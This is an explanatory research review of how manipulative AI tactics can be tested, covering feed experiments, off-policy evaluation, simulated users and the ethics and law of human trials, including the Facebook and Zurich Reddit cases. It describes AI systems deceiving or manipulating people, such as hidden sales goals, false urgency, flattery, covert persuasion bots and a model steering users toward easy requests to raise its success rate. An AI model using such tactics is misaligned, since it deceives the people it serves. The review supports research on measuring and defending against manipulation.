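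Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. A study that recorded only behaviour would have missed the feed's effect on their beliefs about others.

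Brief exposure to slanted recommendations seems to have little effect on polarization, according to a 2025 paper on YouTube, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Stray and colleagues group the paper with studies on simulated platforms (imitation websites used by real people) and warn that such results may not apply to ordinary use.

### Who takes part and who leaves

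Each method restricts who can take part. Meta could recruit people with invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds and change what they saw on any device. The browser extensions worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only on the web. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues could still see their ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

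An extension also can't search the platform for more posts. It can easily push down a post that the platform has sent, but to add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds.

Experiments on live feeds can lose many participants. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension for Stray and colleagues, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Piccardi and colleagues lost most of their potential participants before the experiment began. On one of their two recruitment platforms, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because the others had unsuitable devices or browsers. The team also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political.

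Neither extension study found evidence that the change to the feed affected who dropped out. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not, and further checks suggested dropout did not explain the results. Even when the comparison is fair, the findings may not apply to people who would never install an extension or accept payment to change their feed.

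Participants' awareness also differed between the studies. In the final survey by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use a particular feed. Those people knew which feed they had, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

### Why some experiments found no effect

The table shows the effects on feelings towards the parties, the outcome that most of these experiments share.

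| Experiment | People | Length of change | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 727 | 7 days | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 529 | 7 days | 23% more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
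| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off | None detected |

Short exposure doesn't explain why some changes to feeds had an effect and others didn't. Hostile posts had an effect within a week, while three months with fewer like-minded sources had none that the researchers could detect. But none of the experiments covers the years that many people spend on these platforms.

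Differences in how many political posts the experiments removed, and how hostile those posts were, fit the results better. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, participants saw about 51 fewer posts a day from like-minded sources. But only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political, so the change may have removed just three or four political posts a day, and many of those were probably mild. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 a day, chosen for their hostility. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that people get political information from many places besides Facebook.

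Some attitudes also change more easily than others. Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions on current events shifted, but they found no effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation. People may have held their views on a new criminal investigation less firmly than their feelings about a party they had opposed for years. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the opposing party by targeting hostile posts.

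The direction of the change may also matter. Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure to like-minded sources, partly for ethical reasons, and they acknowledge that increasing it might have had a larger effect. The results from switching X's algorithm on and off offer some support for this idea.

Experiments that change individual users' feeds may also miss effects that appear only when a whole platform changes. Someone with a calmer feed still has friends who read and share the usual posts, and politicians and journalists still write for the usual algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for all users would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, though they could not test this. A simulation can change everyone's feed at once, so a larger effect in simulation would not necessarily mean the simulated users were too easy to influence.

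Simulations may also exaggerate how much feeds change people. These experiments can't show whether they do, because nobody has tested the same feed change on simulated users and on people and measured the same attitudes in both. Researchers could start by repeating the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues with simulated users, giving them the same feeds, asking them the same question about the other party, and comparing the change with the roughly 2 degrees found in people.

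Researchers chose some of these feeds' rankings by hand, and the platforms designed theirs largely for engagement. None came from a policy trained to shift attitudes. Such a policy could learn which posts affect each person and keep showing them, so a null result for a general change to the feed is weak evidence about what it could do. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the shift in users' tastes made them more engaged. X's algorithm shifted people's opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that this shift increased their engagement.

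### Do tastes change with exposure?

The simulated users in that study changed their tastes for content in general, not their politics. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's enjoyment of comics depends on what they have just seen. Bandit algorithms learn which option brings the most reward, and the standard versions assume that a person's average enjoyment of each option stays the same.

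Participants read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each one from 1 to 9. For 40 people, the series rotated, so each comic came from a different series than the last. Another 38 people read all ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Everyone saw the same comics, so if tastes were fixed, the two groups' average ratings should have been about the same.

Ratings were higher with rotation for three of the five series, by 0.57 points for a liberal political comic, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for one about a family. Leqi and colleagues conclude that preferences changed within half an hour. People who seldom read comics preferred rotation for all five series, while daily readers preferred to read each series in a block.

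This evidence is weaker than it looks. The team calculated its 95% intervals as if each person's ten ratings of a series were independent, so the intervals are too narrow. Some people give higher ratings than others whatever they read. If one group happened to include a few more of these people, its ratings would be higher for all five series, which is the pattern among both occasional and daily readers. Each of those comparisons involved fewer than 50 people.

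Even if the differences are real, they may reflect boredom rather than a lasting change in taste. Asking the same people to rate new comics from each series a week later, in the same order for everyone, would help separate the two.

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users came to like whatever filled their feed, but the occasional readers enjoyed a series less when it filled theirs. A policy trained on those simulated users could learn to keep showing the same content to people who were getting bored with it.

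## Can logged interactions replace a new human trial?

Online services record what they show people and what those people do next. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a new policy would have performed, which seems to offer evidence about real people without a new experiment. The estimates can be accurate for single choices among options that the service has already tried at random, but they are much less accurate for tactics that unfold over a conversation.

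### Reweighting old records

Suppose a charity's chatbot ends each conversation with a randomly chosen request for a donation, sending an ordinary one (A) 90% of the time and an urgent one (B) 10% of the time. The charity wants to estimate the donation rate if it always sent B. Of 1,000 recorded conversations, 100 contain B, and 20 of those led to a donation. Each of the 100 represents ten conversations, so it gets a weight of 10, and the 900 conversations with A get a weight of 0. The estimated donation rate is 20 × 10 / 1,000, or 20%.

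The general formula, called inverse propensity scoring, also covers policies that treat different people differently. It is the average, over all records, of

reward × π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x).

Here *a* is the action in the record, *x* is what the system knew about the person and the situation, and the two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old policies would take that action. In the example, the reward is 1 for a donation and 0 otherwise. The ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 for B and 0/0.9 = 0 for A. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) explains that the estimate is right on average if the old probabilities are known, but can vary widely when the two policies differ a lot.

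The effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the formula as

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the charity, this is 1,000² / (100 × 10²), or 100. The estimate is therefore about as precise as a trial that sent B to 100 people, with a 95% interval from roughly 12% to 28%.

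Now suppose the chatbot sends five messages per conversation, and the new policy would send B every time. The old policy would have done that in one conversation in 100,000, so the charity can expect 0.01 matches among its 1,000 records. It will almost certainly find none and estimate a donation rate of zero. If it did find one, that conversation would have a weight of 100,000, and if that person had donated, the estimated donation rate would be 10,000%.

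### What the corrections trade away

One way to stabilize the estimates is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of records. If the old policy had happened to send B to 120 people and 24 had donated, the basic formula would give 24%, while dividing by the total weight would give 20%, which is still the donation rate after B. This method adds a small bias, which shrinks as records accumulate.

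Clipping caps the weights so that no single record can dominate the estimate. With a cap of 5, the charity's estimate for B would fall from 20% to 10%. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, point out that the bias this introduces is small only if the actions that the new policy favours work badly. Clipping can therefore make an effective tactic look weak because the old policy seldom used it. In one test at the advertising company Criteo, no cap was satisfactory, because the estimate was stable enough only with a cap below 100, while the team could guarantee a small enough bias only with one above 10²³.

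Developers often clip the weights and then divide by their total, which assumes that the clipped records resemble the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Registered customers make up 10% of users, and a new policy raises their average value from 10 to 12. Everyone else has a value of 1 under either policy. The true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1, but if clipping removes 30% of the registered customers' weight, the estimate is 1.8, so the new policy appears worse than the old one. The same error could occur with a manipulative policy that affects only a vulnerable minority.

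Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. The estimate is the average of

predicted reward under the new policy + weight × (actual reward − predicted reward).

Suppose a model predicts that 15% of people will donate after B. That would be 15 of the 100 people who received B, but 20 donated. Each of the five extra donations has a weight of 10, so together they add 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points, raising the estimate to 20%. With enough data, the method works if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right. However, *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that the method still depends on the effective sample size. The model also does little to reduce the uncertainty when the outcome is mostly chance, as with adverts that one viewer in a thousand clicks.

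Developers can also drop the weights and rely on the model alone, which is called the direct method. This reintroduces a simulator, because a model that predicts a person's response to each message is a simulated user. For a longer interaction, the model must also predict how each message changes the person's later responses, as Hsu and colleagues' YouTube Music simulator did. The direct method can evaluate even a tactic that never appears in the records, but only by extrapolating. Saito and colleagues warn that the model's error is hard to determine from the data.

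### Four obstacles for influence tactics

If the old policy never used a tactic learned in simulation, there are no records of it to reweight. Random exploration, in which a policy sometimes chooses its action at random and records the probability of that choice, solves this only for tactics among the options it chooses from. Chatbots also rarely send the same message twice, so researchers would have to group messages by tactic, and labellers often disagree about which tactic a message contains.

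Unrecorded factors can also distort the estimate. If human fundraisers had sent B mainly to people who sounded generous on the phone, B would look too effective, and weighting could correct this only if the records showed how people sounded. Random exploration solves this problem. Netflix uses it to choose artwork and video previews, and *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) explains that the company records the exact probability of each choice at the time it is made.

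Medical records usually lack this protection, since doctors choose treatments for reasons that may not be written down. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, estimated a policy's value in two ways. The estimates differed by 0.055, well over the researchers' limit of 0.02. Adjusting the outcome for confounding reduced the gap to 0.007. The smaller gap is reassuring, but both methods could still share an error from something nobody recorded.

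The third obstacle is that effects build up over many turns. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated treatment policies on the records of 500 patients. For the two policies based on language models, the effective sample size was about 2. For one of them, a single patient carried 63% of the total weight, even though the team had capped the weight at each step. The team also used model-based estimates, which don't depend on the effective sample size in the same way but do depend on the model.

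Random exploration helps with long interactions, but not enough, because few logged conversations match the new policy at every turn. If the charity's old policy had tossed a coin between A and B at each of five turns, about 31 of 1,000 conversations would match a policy that always sends B. Over twelve turns, about one in 4,096 would.

The last obstacle is that services record clicks and purchases but seldom attitudes. Random exploration can't fix this, so researchers have to ask people about their attitudes. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial called ADAPT that would combine random exploration with surveys. For 36 weeks, an app would decide twice a day, except on Sundays, whether to suggest exercise to each of 75 people, and a weekly survey would ask how they feel about being active.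 While suggestions are switched on, the app would keep the probability of sending one between 10% and 90%, so that researchers could use the records to evaluate other policies. But each weekly answer would follow twelve decisions, so the records would be of little use for evaluating a policy that prescribes all twelve.

### Comparisons with live tests

Gilotte and colleagues checked several estimates against 39 live A/B tests at Criteo, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations in total. They left out unclipped estimates because their confidence intervals were too wide to support any decision.

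| Method | Correlation with live results | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipping, rescaled for everyone together | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Clipping, rescaled by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Clipping, rescaled for each situation | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Clipping alone always underestimated the new policy, and most of the live tests with a clear result were improvements, which explains the negative correlation. The best method missed few improvements, but almost half of the improvements it predicted were not real. It was accurate enough to choose candidates for a live test, but not to replace the live test.

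Saito and colleagues tested the methods under better conditions. For a week in 2019, the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN ran two policies side by side, one that recommended items at random and one that learned which items people clicked. The random policy's true click rate was 0.35% and the learning policy's was 0.50%, a gap of 0.15 percentage points. The team used the learning policy's records to estimate the random policy's click rate, and the table shows the typical error in percentage points.

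| Method | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Direct method | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, with large weights reduced | 0.08 | 0.03 |

With 10,000 records, the typical error of inverse propensity scoring was larger than the gap between the policies. With 300,000, it was about a third of the gap. The direct method did not become more accurate with more records, as one would expect if its error came mainly from a wrong model. For men's and women's items analysed separately, the direct method was the most accurate with 10,000 records, but the doubly robust version with reduced weights was the most accurate with 300,000. A company that doesn't yet know the true answer would struggle to choose between the two methods.

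In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Guo, Tong and colleagues used Netflix records with known probabilities to estimate how much each row of titles on the homepage adds to engagement. They clipped extreme probabilities and required at least 100 observations per row. Their estimates explained 82% of the variation in the results of 11 live A/B tests that removed rows (R² = 0.82). This is the closest match among these studies, but the rows were already in use, and predicting the effect of removing a familiar row is easier than predicting the effect of a new tactic.

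Developers can also use weighted records to train a policy, where the ceiling on weights still matters. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), raising the ceiling from about 20 to about 148 in experiments at YouTube reduced the time people spent watching by 0.52%. Too little clipping made the recommender worse in this case, even though clipping had hidden real improvements at Criteo.

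### Replaying recorded conversations

Weighting is impractical for chatbots that can write almost any reply, so developers often take recorded conversations, stop each one at a user's message and have the new model answer. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this with 4,832 conversations for an assistant at Meta. A classifier trained on old records predicted whether each new reply would bring the user back within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests then converted the classifier's scores, along with other information about the models, into a predicted change in engagement.

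The team tested the formula, without further changes, on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Of its 75 definite predictions, 58 were correct and none pointed in the wrong direction; the live results for the other 17 were inconclusive. The classifier alone made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 pointed in the wrong direction.

All 31 of those errors came from comparisons between models of different capability, and the formula's term for this difference accounted for much of the correction. When the two models were equally capable, 25 of the formula's 42 definite predictions were correct, compared with 23 of 40 for the classifier alone. Comparing two tactics within one model would be like these equal-capability comparisons, where past A/B tests added little. In addition, the measured outcome was engagement, which a manipulative reply might increase.

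Replaying conversations also fails to capture how a model changes what people ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models that draft emails. Both give usable answers to 90% of routine requests, but the newer model handles 70% of difficult requests and the older one only 30%. The newer model therefore does at least as well on any fixed set of requests. However, its routine answers are more often excellent, so people bring it harder problems. In a live test with 100 users per model, 80 people would follow up with a difficult request when using the newer model, compared with 10 when using the older one. Over two turns, the newer model would succeed 81% of the time and the older one 87%.

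Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things. The replay compares the models on the same requests, while the live test includes how each model changes what people ask. Li shows that both methods must favour the same model if its lead on the old requests is large enough relative to how much people's requests change and how unevenly the new model performs across them. The example also suggests that a model could raise its success rate by steering people towards easy requests, a tactic that a replay can't detect.

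Replays of logged interactions are better suited to measuring what a model does than how people react. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and developers can check the forecast after release. The same method could estimate how often a model would flatter people or create false urgency in realistic conversations, but an experiment would still have to measure whether those tactics worked.

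### Language-model samples or a few real ones

A new service has no records, so developers might ask a language model to invent some. Albers, de Groot and colleagues tested this in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), using data from four studies of digital health programs, three for people preparing to quit smoking and one for mental well-being. They told five language models to imagine being a user in a given state, such as low confidence, and to predict the user's response to an action and their next state. They then trained policies on 500 such predictions per action and compared these policies with ones learned from the real data.

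Every policy based on a language model beat the worst or random policy. Only one matched the best policy learned from real data, and that was in a study with just two actions (giving human feedback or not). The best language models predicted behavior about as well as human raters did, so part of the difficulty is that other people's behavior is hard to predict.

The study closest to influence tactics was arguably the hardest to predict. It compared persuasive strategies such as appeals to authority and consensus. Only one language model predicted people's responses better than simple rules that ignored the data. The human raters did worse than a rule that always predicted the average effort.

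Across the four studies, 40 to 200 real samples per action gave more accurate estimates of people's responses than any number of language-model samples. Adding more than about 200 language-model samples barely helped. The comparison somewhat favours the real samples, because the team drew them from the same data it used as the correct answer. The team also tested the policies only in simulations built from the human data, not on new people, so the study does not show how well any of them would work in practice.

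### When logs are enough

Logs can replace a new trial if the old policy used the tactic at random, the service recorded the probabilities and the relevant outcome, and the effective sample size is large enough. If the old policy used the tactic 10% of the time, about 3,900 records, each of a single decision by a different person, would include enough people exposed to it to detect a standardised effect of 0.2. Even then, researchers are reusing an earlier experiment on people, because the old policy's random choices were an experiment.

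If the tactic is rare in the logs or the estimate relies heavily on a model, logs are useful only for screening candidates. The bank Nubank already uses simulation this way to screen changes to its customer-service agents, but *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) says that deployment decisions still depend on real customers' outcomes. In a safety check, a low estimate of a tactic's effect should not clear the tactic if the old policy seldom used it, because clipping may have hidden the effect.

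Researchers need new human participants when a tactic is absent from the logs, works over a long conversation or might change what people believe or want. Old data can still improve that trial. The ADAPT team used an earlier randomised trial to build a simulator and compare possible designs before testing one on people. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that off-policy methods can also make the live test more precise when the two policies being compared often choose the same action.

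## What limits do ethics and law put on these tests?

In a new trial of a manipulative tactic, informed consent requires researchers to tell people what the study involves before they agree to take part. But tactics such as a hidden sales goal or false urgency often work only while people don't expect them, so the more researchers disclose, the less the experiment resembles the situation they want to study. Simulation avoids this conflict. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, warnings cut AI persuasion by about half.

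### How much to tell participants

Some researchers tell participants almost everything. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) warned participants that some chatbot scenarios might be misleading or emotionally manipulative, and let them skip any they objected to, though nobody did. But participants read and discussed the scenarios with a moderator, so the study recorded what they thought of manipulation, not whether it would have influenced them.

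The consent form for *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) stated that information in the study might be inaccurate. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and everyone who had heard it argue for a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to the procedures without knowing that the assistant had an incentive, and learned about it at the end. An ethics board approved the deception.

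Velez and colleagues asked for more general consent. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. They used the chatbot for four weeks before it started arguing about basic income, but some still noticed. The group with the persuasive chatbot rated it 0.13 SD higher for trying to persuade them than people with the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and was 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it.

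Warning participants could also lead a trial to rank tactics in the wrong order, because a warning probably weakens the effect of a hidden sales goal more than that of an argument based on facts.

### What the other safeguards cost

Debriefing means explaining the study afterwards, including any deception. It limits the harm but spoils any later survey, as it would have in the experiments on hidden goals and warnings. Researchers can postpone it until after the last survey, but this leaves participants misled for longer.

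*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such experiments with medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those trials use the lowest dose that works. The equivalent would be the mildest version of a tactic that still has a measurable effect, but halving an effect quadruples the number of people a trial needs. If half the dose has half the effect, halving the dose doubles the total manipulation across the group, even though each person receives half as much.

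Researchers also keep the stakes low. *The Hidden Puppet Master* ruled out self-harm and explicit threats, and participants in the evacuation study only played the role of residents. The sycophancy experiments suggested that people with nothing at stake may be easier to sway than they would be in real life.

Researchers can also let participants make a real purchase or donation and refund it afterwards. The choice costs participants nothing if they know about the refund, but hiding it adds to what the researchers conceal from them.

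Stopping rules end the trial, or one person's part in it, when a preset sign of harm appears, such as a high distress score. Rules that withdraw individuals tend to remove the people the tactic affects most, so an analysis that leaves them out will understate the effect. A trial that stops early because the harm looks large tends to overstate it, for the same reason that the best-scoring of twenty tactics usually looks better than it is.

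### When researchers may skip consent

The 2009 US rule that Sen and colleagues cite lets an ethics board waive consent under four conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the research must be impractical to carry out without the waiver, and participants should get further information afterwards where appropriate.

The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst gives a similar list in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She adds that participants must be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing, and that research inside a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, as research in a school does.

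Arguably the hardest condition to meet is that no other method would work. Simulated users and old records often give the wrong effect size, so a researcher can fairly say that they don't replace human participants. It is harder to justify using people who haven't volunteered, now that Velez and colleagues have run a covert experiment for eight weeks with participants' general consent.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

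For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people without asking them, to test whether friends' emotions spread through posts (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For some users, each post containing a positive word had a 10 to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. For others, this applied to posts containing a negative word. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random.

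People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Seeing fewer negative posts reduced negative words by 0.07 points. Both effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. The study counted words, so it shows that people wrote differently but is weaker evidence that they felt differently.

*Emotional Contagion*, part of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies two main objections to Facebook's experiment: users had consented to nothing beyond the company's terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The paper on the experiment argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. But according to *In re*, a case page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Cornell University,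 where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

Some critics worried about rare but serious harm. A privacy activist pointed out in Goel (2014), *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*, that an average effect of one word in a thousand is little evidence of what happened to the few users who were already depressed. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified it. He explained that the team had wanted to investigate the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out.

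In the journal's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on human subjects, but that its data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US senator asked the commission to investigate, and the Irish and British data regulators said they would look into the matter.

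The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists defended the study in *Nature*, writing that it was controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that companies study users' behaviour for profit anyway, and that punishing one for publishing its results makes nobody better off.

In October 2014, Facebook's chief technology officer announced new research rules in *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). He conceded that the company should have considered non-experimental methods and sought wider review. A panel of Facebook's own staff would now review studies of emotions or of particular groups. EPIC (2014) called this an improvement but still had questions about advertising companies testing on people. In the 2020 election experiment on like-minded sources, academics and Meta did ask users for consent.

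### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people mark replies that change their minds. Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment. The team wrote in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) that earlier experiments used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, so the results might not reflect real persuasion.

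The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The generic version used only the post. For the personalised version, another language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third version imitated comments that had succeeded on the forum. For all three, the system drafted 16 replies and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply before it was posted.

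The generic AI comments changed the poster's mind 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the imitation ones 9%, compared with 3% for people's replies. The comparison with people is weak because nobody assigned posts at random to humans or AI. The team also dropped posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. The comparison between the AI versions is better and suggests that profiling users added little or nothing. The experiment doesn't show whether the simulated judge improved the comments, because the team never posted a randomly chosen draft.

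The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The moderators said they are glad to help researchers who ask first.

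The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had given informed consent.

Their paper said the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university, however, said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university adds in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, so responsibility lay with the researchers.

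Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The principal investigator received a warning. The researchers later issued a "full and deeply felt apology" and decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.

Some of the damage was scientific. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, recounts that forum members asked how the team knew it had persuaded people rather than other bots. The team had reported that users never suspected AI, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

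For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers chose partial disclosure, labelling their accounts as research bots only in the profiles. They acknowledge that some members may not have noticed the labels and recommend clearer ones in future.

### What EU law forbids

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be either the objective or the effect, so a company can't defend a product merely by saying that it wanted engagement. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities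 due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. The Act therefore treats a university that builds a manipulative chatbot for one consented experiment very differently from a company that tries the same chatbot on customers. Data protection law still applies to both. In the Reddit case, Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users, although Swiss rather than EU law governs her office.

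The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code focuses on manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so a chatbot that delays a goodbye would probably fall outside it. Developers can choose among several kinds of evaluation, including simulations and studies with people.

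### What laboratories test before release

Google added harmful manipulation to its rules on severe risks in 2025. A representative told Axios that the company's new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). An internal ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised these tests, which are the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) describes them as the foundation for how Google DeepMind tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. She cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it, and says the company is still working out how to test higher-stakes situations ethically.

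The control group in these studies read information cards instead of talking to a chatbot, so some of the measured effect could come from having a conversation rather than from manipulation.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions need a new assessment only if they have gained capabilities that could undermine the original safety judgement. Google may use lighter tests, including automated benchmarks, to check that a model is still below a danger threshold. The rules for these assessments include no criteria for when a test must involve people, so an updated model could reach the public without a new human trial.

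OpenAI has tested persuasion on simulated targets. Its 2024 system card for o1 reported games in which the model tried to talk another language model into donating money or saying a codeword. OpenAI has also tested persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, and the forum's moderators compared this approach favourably with the Zurich experiment. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks.

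### Whether to publish what works

The moderators in the Zurich case asked the university to block publication because they feared it would encourage more unauthorised experiments. The university replied that this was outside its powers and would be disproportionate given the value of the findings. According to The Decoder, the researchers stressed that their results could help defend people against AI manipulation.

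The case for publishing is that people need to know the tactics to defend against them. Smith and colleagues could not have warned people about manipulative replies without a list of what to look for, and regulators can't weigh harms that only companies have measured. Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat its human studies.

The case against publishing is that a scammer can use the same findings to choose an approach. The risk probably depends on what researchers release. Salespeople have known about flattery and urgency for centuries, so an effect size for either adds little to what a manipulator can do. A trained policy, or a reward model like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built, is more dangerous because a manipulator can use it without understanding why it works. Researchers could publish the tactics, effects and questionnaires but share such models only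 with people who study defences, though outsiders would then find it harder to check the results.
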